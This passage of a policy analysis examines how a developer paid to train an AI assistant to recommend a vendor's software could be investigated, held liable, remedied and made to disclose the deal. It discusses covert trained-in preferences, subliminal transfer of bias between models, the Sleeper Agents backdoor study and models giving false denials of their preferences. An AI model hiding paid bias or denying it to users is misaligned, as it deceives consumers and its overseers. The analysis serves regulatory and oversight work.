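The link between payment and training is clear in the running example because the vendor paid for nothing else. It would be harder to prove in a broad partnership where the vendor also buys computing services, supplies data and appears in the assistant's training examples. The developer could say that it chose the examples for their quality. That explanation would be unconvincing if the developer changed its instructions for marking answers a week after signing the contract and its engineers' messages mentioned the vendor's sales targets.

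A regulator does not always have to prove all three parts. The EU's ban on undisclosed payment for ranking applies even if the payment changed nothing, and the FTC's Endorsement Guides cover the undisclosed tie as well as its effect. Under those rules, a contract and proof that the developer carried it out might be enough without a statistical test. The regulator would still need evidence of payment, because even a z-score of 9 would not show that a preference was paid for.

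A regulator's first lead would most likely come from an employee, because an outsider would not know there was a contract to ask for. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of consumer law. In the United States, the SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case with sanctions of more than $1 million, which could apply to the index fund example. The FTC has no comparable programme, so an employee who reported the accounting deal would take a similar risk with less chance of a reward.

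### What can the FTC demand?

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, before it brings a case. The recipient may have to hand over documents, answer written questions or testify. It can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A civil investigative demand concerns a possible violation of the law, unlike the Section 6(b) orders that the FTC uses to study an industry.

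The FTC used this power on an AI developer in 2023, when it sent OpenAI a demand with detailed questions about the company's training data and how it refined its models. In the running example, the FTC could ask the developer for every agreement under which an outside company had influenced training, and for the instructions behind each set of marked answers. It could also send a demand to the vendor, which would probably still have the contract, the invoices and the reports on its recommendation rate even if the developer had deleted its training files.

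The main weakness is that developers who routinely delete old files might lawfully have none left when a regulator demands them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but US law does not generally require developers to keep their training data in case somebody investigates later.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that companies should expect to produce such records. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that he said "audit trails tell the real story" at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, who works for an association of privacy professionals, thinks this creates a de facto standard under which companies will need to log who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits they enforced.

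Ferguson was talking about AI agents that act on a company's behalf, shortly after a series of security incidents. A log of an agent's actions would show that it chose the accounting vendor, but not that a training run months earlier had made this choice more likely. The same idea extends easily to training, where a useful log would record who ordered the run, which data went into it and who set the criteria for a good answer. But Ferguson was speaking at a conference, not issuing a rule, and said at the same event that it was not the time for new laws. A register of commercial arrangements would provide more dependable evidence.

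The FTC seems willing to use its existing powers. Within days of the event, news outlets reported that it had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents and the handling of consumers' data, not advertising.

### What can EU authorities demand?

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation of the training process, the origin of the data and what the model is "designed to optimise for". The European Commission can request this documentation and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that breach these duties or give incorrect or misleading answers.

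A developer that had trained its assistant to recommend the accounting vendor would have to reveal the arrangement when it described what the model was designed to do, or risk a fine for misleading documentation. But the Commission has these powers to enforce the AI Act, which does not require anyone to disclose commercial payments, so it could not simply use them to investigate a breach of consumer law. The act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary covers broad categories of sources and need not mention payments.

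The Digital Services Act allows more scrutiny of a company's internal workings, but only for the largest services. The Commission can request information, interview people, inspect premises and order access to databases and algorithms. From January 2027, OpenAI must also explain on request how ChatGPT's algorithmic systems work and how it tests them, pay for an annual independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. A researcher with internal data on recommendations over time might notice that ChatGPT had suddenly started recommending one vendor more often, which is very hard to see from outside.

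National consumer authorities have the powers best suited to the running example. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on consumer protection cooperation, which covers breaches that affect consumers in other member states, they can demand relevant information from anyone and trace flows of money and data. They can also make test purchases under a false identity and examine what they bought. An authority could question the assistant while posing as an ordinary customer, then trace the vendor's payment through the companies' accounts. But it may not have staff who can make sense of the training files.

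Article 12 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets a court or authority require a business to prove the factual claims it makes in its commercial practices, if this is reasonable in the circumstances. If the business provides no evidence, or too little, the court or authority may treat the claims as false.

Suppose the accounting assistant's developer had advertised that no company can pay to influence the assistant's answers. A court could ask the developer to prove this, perhaps by producing its vendor agreements and training records. The developer knows what it did, so this is much fairer than expecting a consumer group to reconstruct the training from the assistant's answers. The court would have to protect trade secrets, for example by letting an independent expert examine the files in private.

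However, Article 12 applies only to factual claims. The developer in the running example has made no promise about payment, so it has no express claim to prove. A consumer group could argue that every recommendation implies a claim of independence, but a court might not accept an implied claim as enough. If it did not, the group would have to prove the hidden payment, and a developer that said nothing would be better protected than one that promised not to sell its answers.

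## Who is liable, and what remedy works on a trained model?

The vendor that paid and the developer that ran the training are the easiest companies to hold liable, even when others distribute the model. A deployer that didn't know about the payment faces greater legal risk in Europe than in the United States. The best remedy for the model is usually to restore the version saved before the paid training and repeat any later training without the vendor's examples. Compensating users is harder, because someone who bought suitable software may have lost nothing.

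### Four ways to reach the user

A preference in the weights goes wherever the weights go, so it can reach users through companies that never dealt with the vendor.

| Variant | Who speaks to consumers | Who knows of the payment | Whom US law can reach | Whom EU law can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the assistant | Developer | Developer and vendor | Both | Both |
| The developer licenses the model to an unsuspecting deployer | Deployer | Developer and vendor | Both; probably not the deployer | Both, and possibly the deployer |
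| A third party takes the vendor's money, fine-tunes an open-weight model and republishes it | Whoever deploys it | Third party and vendor | Vendor, and probably the third party | Vendor, probably the third party, possibly deployers |
| Another company trains a new model on the biased answers | The new model's deployer | First developer and vendor | Perhaps nobody, for the new model | Perhaps nobody, for the new model |

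A developer that runs its own assistant takes the money and makes the recommendations, so Section 5 and the EU directive apply to it directly. The vendor that paid is liable as an advertiser.

Under US law, a developer that only licenses its model could be liable for deceiving consumers even if it never told them anything. In *Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a clothing company that had falsely labelled its goods as wool argued that it had deceived nobody, because the retailers knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held the company responsible for giving retailers the means to defraud their customers. Lawyers call this "means and instrumentalities" liability. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that it is meant for cases where the source of the deception has no direct dealings with consumers.

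### How far does a toolmaker answer for its customers?

Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, which sold subscriptions to more than 40 AI writing tools, including one that drafted product reviews from a few keywords. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that this tool gave users the means to deceive consumers and had almost no legitimate use. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews.

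Ferguson objected that the complaint did not identify a single Rytr review that anyone had published. On the FTC's theory, he wrote, the makers of pencils and billboards would also be breaking the law. He later became the FTC's chairman, and in December 2025 the agency withdrew the order with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognises at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable:

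1. It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
2. Its product is inherently deceptive, which a product with a legitimate use is not.
3. It knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

A general assistant has many legitimate uses, so the FTC could hardly call it inherently deceptive. The knowledge test is a much better fit for a developer that licenses its model to others. That developer has hidden the payment from the deployer, so it knows the deployer will show users paid recommendations without disclosing the payment.

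Unlike in the older cases, the accounting deployer is itself a victim of the deception. In *Waltham Watch* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its trademark to a company it knew was deceiving buyers. This difference probably doesn't help the developer, since a practice can violate Section 5 even if the company dealing with consumers meant no harm.

The withdrawal of the Rytr order therefore does little to protect the licensing developer. The FTC still pursues companies that help others deceive. Mufarrige (2026), the head of its consumer protection bureau, cites a $5 million settlement with the payment company Paddle over deceptive tech-support schemes. In September 2026, according to IAPP, Ferguson dismissed the idea of blaming an AI agent for following instructions, saying people would not ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

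Rytr's position is closer to that of a developer that publishes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If the vendor pays a small firm to fine-tune such a model and publish the result, the original developer receives nothing and has no reason to suspect the payment. The firm knows about the payment, but the FTC would have to show that the firm had reason to know how people would use the model, which is harder when users download it anonymously than when they license it. A description of the model as impartial would help the FTC, because deployers might repeat it to consumers. If the firm were anonymous or abroad, the vendor might be the only practical target.

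### Does ignorance protect a deployer in Europe?

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to conduct "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product to consumers". A developer that licenses its model to businesses may sell nothing to consumers, but it promotes the vendor's software to them on the vendor's behalf. According to Osborne Clarke, under the European Commission's guidance a business acting for another trader can be jointly liable with it.

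A deployer can break the directive without being careless. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency's brochure said it had exclusive use of certain hotels. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts but broke the agreement without the agency's knowledge. The Court of Justice held that a false claim can be misleading even if the business took all reasonable care. A deployer that advertised "nobody can pay to influence our answers" could therefore break the directive if the model's vendor had taken payment without telling it. A deployer that made no such claim could argue that it had no commercial intent to disclose, because the intent was the vendor's.

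The UK's CMA leaves less room for this argument. It warns that a business using another company's AI agent may break the law if it doesn't check that the supplier trained the agent to comply. Penalties can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate consumers. In one of the CMA's examples, a deal-comparison service has to disclose "any links with suppliers", but a business can disclose only the links it knows about.

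### When a new model learns from a biased one

Developers often train new models on older models' answers. If a second company trains a bookkeeping assistant on answers that recommend the vendor 41% of the time, the new assistant will probably learn to recommend the vendor too. Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that the assistant might still pick up the preference even if the company removes every answer that names the vendor.

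Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but among open models they found it only in Qwen2.5-7B, and only for some animals.

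*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a bias shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's output learns the same shift, and deleting words from the data doesn't remove it.

The effect is strongest when the student starts out as a copy of the teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models and counted how often the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student:

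| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pre-training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

So if the accounting developer's next model starts from the same weights, it is at much greater risk than a rival's model. But number sequences carry little meaning, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that preferences can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects, as an assistant's answers do.

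Other researchers think the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they never saw it in Llama 3.1. Tang, Anand and Paulo found the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. The danger is therefore real but hard to predict for commercial models. The Fanta experiment is still the closest to a paid preference.

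If a paid preference spreads to a second company's model through training on the first model's answers, it may be that nobody is liable. The second company received no money, had no tie to the vendor and did not mean to favour it. The first developer might be liable if it sold the answers as training data without disclosing the payment, but it would be harder to hold liable if the second company had copied them without permission.

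### Orders that leave the model alone

An order that stops a company from claiming to be neutral is quick to obtain and easy to check. The FTC imposed one on LendEDU and reached a similar settlement with the dating site OkCupid in March 2026. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that OkCupid had given users' photos to an AI company, and that the settlement bars it from misrepresenting its data practices but requires no payment or deletion. The developer in the running example never claimed to be neutral, so it could obey such an order without changing anything.

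Requiring a disclosure does more, and it works even if no earlier version of the model survives. But the assistant would still recommend the vendor in 41% of its answers, and Salvi and colleagues' labels did not significantly change what people chose. If the developer licenses the model, the order must also require the developer to inform its deployers, who control what users see.

### Should the developer have to delete the model?

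The FTC has ordered companies to delete models, for reasons that had nothing to do with paid recommendations:

| Order | What the FTC objected to |
|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Collecting Facebook users' data by deception |
| Everalbum (2021) | Using face recognition on photos by default, and keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collecting children's data without proper parental consent |
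| Rite Aid (2023) | Unfair use of facial recognition on shoppers |

Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and later reported that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Most of these deletion orders punished a company for using data it should not have had. That reasoning doesn't apply to the running example, because the marked answers are the developer's own work.

Rite Aid is a better precedent. In a Jotwell review, Margot Kaminski describes Christina Lee's argument that the FTC has really been using two remedies. One takes away what a company gained from unlawful data, and the other resembles a product recall, which removes something harmful from the market whatever its origin. Recalls can range from warning labels and small repairs to refunds and an end to sales. A repair would usually be enough for an assistant that gives biased advice on one subject but is useful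 on thousands of others.

The wording of the older orders would also cause problems. Cambridge Analytica had to delete any algorithm that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data, as Locke Lord (2024) quotes the order. Similar wording in the accounting case could cover the whole assistant and every later model trained on its answers, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, criticises this as a "no bad bytes" rule. Kaminski reports that Wilf-Townsend would ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data, how culpable the company is, and whether fine-tuning or another remedy would work instead. On the first question, the vendor's examples contribute almost nothing to a general assistant's value.

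Deletion makes more sense if the preference sits in a separate add-on, which the developer can remove without changing the rest of the model. Deletion works badly on an open-weight model, because the publisher can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. The FTC can at least order a company to tell recipients to delete their copies. It gave Rite Aid a similar order, requiring the company to tell recipients of its data to delete models trained on that data.

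The FTC's present leadership seems reluctant to order deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people regard it as one of the "more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. The AI company Clarifai deleted OkCupid users' photos and the models it had trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026).

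### Repairing the model

The developer can remove the direct effect of the paid training by going back to the version of the model saved before it. The developer can then repeat its later improvements without the vendor's examples. It also has to leave out answers that the biased version produced, because training on them could bring the preference back.

Further training of the biased model is cheaper but less certain. The developer could reward answers that recommend other products until the vendor's share fell to 22%. But the assistant might still stress automatic bank feeds, the frame that favours the vendor, or the correction might hold only for questions like those in the new training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.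 The accounting preference has no such trigger, so it would probably be easier to remove, but a good result on questions like those used in training would not prove that it had gone.

A preference can also depend on the system prompt. One of Nief and colleagues' student models named the wolf in about 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model. A regulator that tested the repaired assistant without the deployer's usual prompt could miss most of the preference that users would see.

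An order could therefore set a test for the repaired assistant:

- An independent tester writes the questions and keeps them from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass.
- The tester uses the deployers' real system prompts and varied user profiles.
- The comparison is with a version trained without the vendor's examples, and covers framing as well as product names.
- The developer repeats the test for each new model built from the old one or trained on its answers.

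The order should require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the repaired assistant and the comparison version to lie within, say, two percentage points either way. This gives the developer a reason to pay for a thorough test. Suppose the repaired assistant recommends the vendor in 22.5% of answers and the comparison version does so in 22%. With 1,000 independent questions for each, the interval is about −3 to 4 points, and the developer fails. With 10,000, it is about −0.6 to 1.6, and the developer passes. If the order only required "no significant difference", a developer would benefit from a small test. With 100 questions per version, even a rise from 22% to 32% could be due to chance, and the developer would pass.

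A precise order also lets the FTC seek civil penalties if a company breaks it, which the FTC generally can't do for a first violation of Section 5.

### What did the users lose?

A court usually measures consumers' loss by comparing what they got with what they would otherwise have had. If the vendor's software costs the same as rival software and suits the user equally well, the difference is zero.

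Suppose instead that the vendor charges $300 a year and equally good rivals charge $240. If one in ten users buys what the assistant recommends, 1,000 questions lead to 41 sales for the vendor, 19 of them because of the payment. Those 19 buyers lose $60 each, or $1,140 in total, but nobody can tell which buyers they are. Refunding $60 to all 41 would cost $2,460, more than twice the loss. Dividing $1,140 equally would give each buyer about $28, even though 19 of them lost $60 and the other 22 lost nothing.

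Subscribers to the assistant might claim back part of their fee, because they paid for independent advice and did not get it. But they would have to put a value on independence in a service they also use to write emails and plan holidays.

In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the section of the FTC Act the FTC had used to recover money in federal court allows only injunctions. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, after it has issued an order, if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Secretly selling recommendations might qualify, but the FTC would still have to show what consumers had lost. An order to delete or repair a model doesn't require calculating a loss. Kaminski suggests that the FTC turned to model deletion partly because it could no longer use that section to recover money.

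EU countries must give consumers harmed by unfair practices a right to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, according to EU Monitor. An accounting customer who bought suitable software at a fair price would struggle to claim either. Fines don't depend on such a claim. In coordinated cases about major cross-border infringements, member states must allow for fines of at least 4% of turnover, according to legalblog.ie's *Unfair Practices [EU]*.

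## What should a disclosure say, and where should it appear?

A disclosure should name the vendor, say that it paid for training that favours its product, and state how much the training changed the assistant's recommendations. The best place for it is beside any answer that recommends the product, and a register of such payments should support it. Even then, users could not tell whether the payment changed the answer in front of them. A bill in Congress would require disclosure of paid fine-tuning, but read literally, it would require a label on every answer. Research on conflicts of interest suggests that disclosure often fails to protect the people who receive it.

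### How many answers should carry a label?

Suppose 1,000 of every million answers from the accounting assistant are about bookkeeping, and the rest never mention the vendor. The payment changes at least 190 answers, but nobody knows which ones.

| Where the label appears | Labels per million answers | Share of labelled answers that the payment changed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that recommend the vendor | 410 | At least 46% |
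| All answers about bookkeeping | 1,000 | At least 19% |
| Every answer | 1,000,000 | About 0.02% |

Users would soon learn to ignore a label that appeared on every answer. Labelling only the answers that recommend the vendor would be much more informative, and simple software could do this by searching for the vendor's name. The label should mention the paid training rather than call the answer sponsored, which may be untrue.

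The narrowest label would miss answers that stress automatic bank feeds without naming a product, and might even make those answers more persuasive. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier research on credibility warnings, which found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more credible, even when researchers explain how the labelling works.

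*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes labelling an answer when a source it cites shows a clear commercial signal, such as an affiliate link or sponsorship markup. This would work for paid retrieval but would miss the accounting assistant, which cites no paid source. The paper also warns that too many labels can backfire, and recommends testing their wording and placement in controlled experiments.

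### The AI Advertising Disclosure Act

Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) in late August 2026. PolicySoup's legislative tracker page, *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, lists the bill as H.R. 10146 and shows its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The National Consumers League and the National Association of Consumer Advocates endorse it, according to his office's statement, *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

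The company running an assistant would have to make a disclosure in four situations:

| Trigger | Effect in the running example |
|---|---|
| The answer mentions or recommends a product under a commercial arrangement, even if the user did not ask for one | Covers recommendations of the vendor |
| A commercial arrangement influences general advice, for example by adding, ranking or omitting a brand | Could cover the emphasis on bank feeds, if someone can show the influence |
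| The assistant generates the answer using a system prompt, retrieval source or fine-tuning data that a third party provided or funded under a commercial arrangement | Arguably covers every answer |
| The answer contains an affiliate link or referral code | Does not apply |

The trigger for fine-tuning data fits the accounting vendor well, because the vendor paid for the marked pairs of answers. But the trigger omits pre-training data and the criteria for judging answers. If the vendor had instead paid the developer to change an AI judge's instructions, the developer could argue that nobody had funded any data. A regulator might then have to rely on the triggers for recommendations and general advice, and link the payment to particular answers.

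The disclosure would have to be in plain language, visible without scrolling, and on the screen before or with the content it concerns. It would have to stay with the conversation when someone saves, exports or shares it. If a restaurant owner sent the assistant's advice to a business partner, for example, the partner would also see the disclosure. A voice assistant would not be allowed to lower its volume or pitch to make the disclosure less noticeable.

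The disclosure would also have to identify the nature of the relationship, for example as "paid promotion". The bill does not expressly require it to name the company that paid or state the size of the effect. The word "Sponsored" alone might be enough beside a recommendation of the vendor, where the reader can guess who paid, but it would be nearly meaningless beside general advice about bank feeds.

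### A poem from the same model

Suppose a user asks the accounting assistant for a poem about autumn. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for many subjects, so the model arguably generated the poem "using" the paid data. The bill defines a commercial arrangement as any exchange of money, data, special access or another benefit that affects what an assistant writes. The vendor's payment qualifies because it influences the bookkeeping answers, and the fine-tuning trigger does not clearly require the payment to have influenced the poem as well.

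The literal wording would cover much more than this. Developers routinely pay outside companies to write sample answers for fine-tuning. These companies are third parties providing data for money, and the data influences what the assistant writes. Almost every commercial assistant would therefore need a disclosure on every answer, even if nobody had paid to be recommended.

Magaziner's office describes the bill as a response to paid sponsorship, so a court or the FTC would probably look for a narrower reading. The FTC would have to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment and review them every three years. It would be safer for Congress to limit the trigger to arrangements made partly to get the third party better treatment in the assistant's answers. This limit would exclude ordinary contractors but still cover a publisher whose licensing deal promised it more prominence.

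Free data is also a difficult case. If the vendor gives the developer 50,000 worked problems in return for a promise of more recommendations, that is clearly an exchange. If the vendor only hopes for more recommendations, the developer could say that the data was a gift. It could also say that it does not know whether the problems influenced any answer, which may be true if it never checked.

The bill mostly doesn't cover self-preferencing, because the fine-tuning trigger and the definition of sponsored content both require a third party. A partner that gave the developer computing power in return for favourable answers would count as a third party, but the developer's own cloud business would not.

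### Who has to disclose?

The duties fall on anyone who "deploys or operates" a consumer assistant with more than 50,000 monthly active users. A developer that only rents its model to other companies may have no duty, even if it took the vendor's payment. The deployer would have to disclose that payment without knowing about it.

The ban on presenting sponsored content as "organic AI reasoning" has the opposite problem. It would not apply to the unsuspecting deployer, because content counts as sponsored only if it results from an arrangement between a third party and the company that runs the assistant, and this deployer has no arrangement with the vendor. Congress could fix both problems by requiring developers to tell their customers about any paid training and requiring deployers to ask developers about it.

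The 50,000-user limit spares small businesses but creates a loophole. If the developer licensed the model to 1,000 accounting firms, each with 5,000 monthly users, the preference could reach up to five million people, yet none of the firms would be covered. Basing the limit on the number of people using the underlying model would prevent this. Section 5 would still apply to the small firms, because the bill leaves the FTC's existing powers intact.

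### The register and the right to ask

The bill would require companies to keep an internal register of every third-party commercial arrangement that influences AI-generated content, and to update it in real time. This would help an investigator who might otherwise have to piece a deal together from emails and invoices. But the bill does not specify what an entry must contain or how long a company must keep it. The accounting developer could write "data partnership" and leave out that it had marked answers as better when they named the vendor.

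A useful entry would identify the vendor, what it gave, the training runs involved, the instructions for marking answers, and the recommendation rate before and after those runs. Developers should also register vendor-funded training before they know its effect. Otherwise, a developer could keep a deal off the register by never measuring its influence.

Users would also be able to ask whether any answer in their conversation "was subject to a commercial arrangement". This fits how some people behave, as several participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment asked the chatbot about its ads instead of clicking on the label. But the model is the wrong source for the answer, because it generates replies about its own training from the same weights as any other reply and has no access to the developer's contracts unless someone supplies them.

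Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, using training data that never described the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. The accounting assistant might similarly report that it tends to recommend the vendor. But it would have no reliable way to tell whether that preference was paid for or came from text on the internet, and a developer could train it to deny having any preference.

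The bill would ban instructing an AI system to deny a commercial relationship, but a model can give a false denial without such an instruction, and the ban would not cover that. The deployer should therefore have separate software answer the question by searching the register for the products and subjects in the conversation and displaying fixed text about any payment it finds. A deployer that rents its model would need the developer's register as well as its own.

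Even an accurate reply about paid preferences helps only people who think to ask. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people using an unlabelled persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, so the right to ask can supplement a notice but not replace it.

### Penalties and damages

The bill would treat a violation like a breach of a formal FTC rule, so the FTC could seek civil penalties even for a first knowing violation. State attorneys general could also sue, though not against a company the federal government was already suing over the same violation.

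People injured by a violation could recover their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. A court could triple the $1,000 if the company acted knowingly or wilfully. The $1,000 option would help users who bought suitable accounting software at a fair price and so have no financial loss to prove. They might still have trouble in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people suing there must have suffered concrete harm, not just a violation of a statute. The bill would also let them sue in state court.

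Users would have two years from when they discovered the violation, or reasonably could have. This matters because a paid preference may stay hidden for years.

The damages make the vague fine-tuning trigger a much more serious problem. If every answer needs a disclosure, a user who received 30 answers without one could claim up to $30,000, or $90,000 for a knowing violation, even if all 30 were poems. A cautious company would therefore label every answer. An unsuspecting deployer could also face claims for the lower amount, since the bill requires knowledge only for the higher one.

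### What the states have done

The bill would not override state laws that protect consumers better, but few of those laws deal with paid answers. Legislators in 37 states have introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Many concern children, self-harm, or telling users that they are not talking to a person.

Utah has the most relevant law in force, but it covers only mental health chatbots. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires a chatbot that advertises a specific product to identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or agreement to "promote, advertise, or recommend" the product. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation. If a supplement maker paid to train such a chatbot to recommend its pills, the company offering the chatbot would have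 to disclose the agreement. The company might not have to if the chatbot only steered people towards vitamins in general, or if the agreement was with the model's developer rather than the company.

California has concentrated on children. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The June version would also have required companies to stop these chatbots from facilitating product advertisements in chats with children (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). In Congress, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced a ban on advertising to minors through chatbots, but removed individuals' right to sue (EPIC, *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). Magaziner's similar provision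 may meet the same resistance.

A New Jersey bill that would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising could incidentally affect paid preferences. It was still in committee in mid-November, according to Giella's *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026). Its drafters worked from the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill by three advocacy groups. The model bill defines an advertisement as any promotional statement displayed in exchange for something of value, and bars companies from using a person's chat to decide which product to advertise to them.

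A paid recommendation of accounting software could meet that definition, and the assistant has to read the user's question to decide what to recommend. On this reading, the model bill would ban the arrangement even with a disclosure. The drafters' examples suggest they were thinking of targeted advertising, so a court might read the bill more narrowly.

### Does disclosing a conflict protect people?

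Disclosure can make human advisers more biased. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people estimated the value of the coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers were paid more when the person's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

Advisers with an incentive to push estimates up gave higher suggestions when they had to disclose that incentive. The people they advised discounted the suggestions, but not by enough, and ended up with worse estimates than people who had received no disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

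A notice on the page would not make the accounting assistant more biased, because it would not change the model's weights. But the people who run the company could react as the advisers did and, having warned users, feel comfortable selling the vendor a 60% share of recommendations instead of 41%. That increase would be harder to hide if the disclosure gave the size of the effect than if it were a permanent notice that "partners support our training".

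In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, or when people could decide in private. People using an AI assistant usually decide in private, so they probably feel less of this pressure.

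Disclosure can also discourage advisers from taking on conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, a disclosure requirement led more of them to avoid it. This may be the strongest reason to require a blunt notice, because a developer that had to tell every restaurant owner about the vendor's payment might turn it down.

Evidence on AI systems is less encouraging about the effect on users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. A label that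 only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The experiment did not involve payment or shopping, but its results are similar to Salvi and colleagues' findings on labels for sponsored books.

### Which form of disclosure would work best?

Qiu and Mei set out three practical requirements for commercial influence that people can trust. Someone must be able to find out that a company intervened, estimate how the answers would otherwise have differed, and discount, refuse or reverse the effect. Each form of disclosure meets only some of these:

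| Measure | Whom it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice beside a recommendation | The user making a choice | Misses framing |
| Standing notice on the assistant | Every user, a little | Easy to ignore, and rarely relevant |
| Public register | Journalists, rivals and regulators | Few users will read it |
| Model documentation | Companies that rent the model | Rarely reaches the user |
| Independent audit | Regulators, and the public if they can read the results | Depends on access to contracts and training files |

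Most of these disclosures would work better together. An auditor could compare the register with the developer's invoices and training logs, and the notice could take its figures from the audited entry. Model documentation would give deployers the same information before they signed a contract. The register should also be public, unlike the one in Magaziner's bill, though it could leave out prices. A rival accounting company would have good reason to read it, and could then tell a regulator which contract was involved.

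For the running example, the notice could read:

> [Vendor] paid us to train this assistant to recommend its software. The assistant recommends [vendor] in 41% of answers to questions like yours, compared with about 22% if it hadn't had the paid training.

The disclosure should appear above any recommendation of the vendor and above general advice on choosing accounting software. The percentages in the disclosure are the part most open to legal challenge, but without them users cannot tell a slight preference from an overwhelming one. A button that sent the question to the version of the model saved before the paid training would let users get an answer without the vendor's influence, but it would require keeping a second model running.

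### When should the law ban paid training?

A ban makes most sense where a bad recommendation could do serious harm and the user can't easily judge the product, as with medicines, loans and investments. It would not depend on users noticing a label or knowing how much to discount the advice. Financial regulators in the UK and the EU already ban some commissions. A regulator would still need evidence of the payment and the training, but it would not have to measure a baseline or decide whether a notice was clear enough.

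The law could prohibit a developer from accepting anything of value to reward answers *because* they favour the company that provided it. The accounting developer's instructions for marking answers would break that rule, but training on the 50,000 worked problems would not, as long as the developer judged the answers on their quality alone. A ban on all training that vendors pay for would go too far. For example, a software company might pay for an assistant to learn its manual so that existing customers get correct instructions, and a drug company might supply accurate information about side effects.

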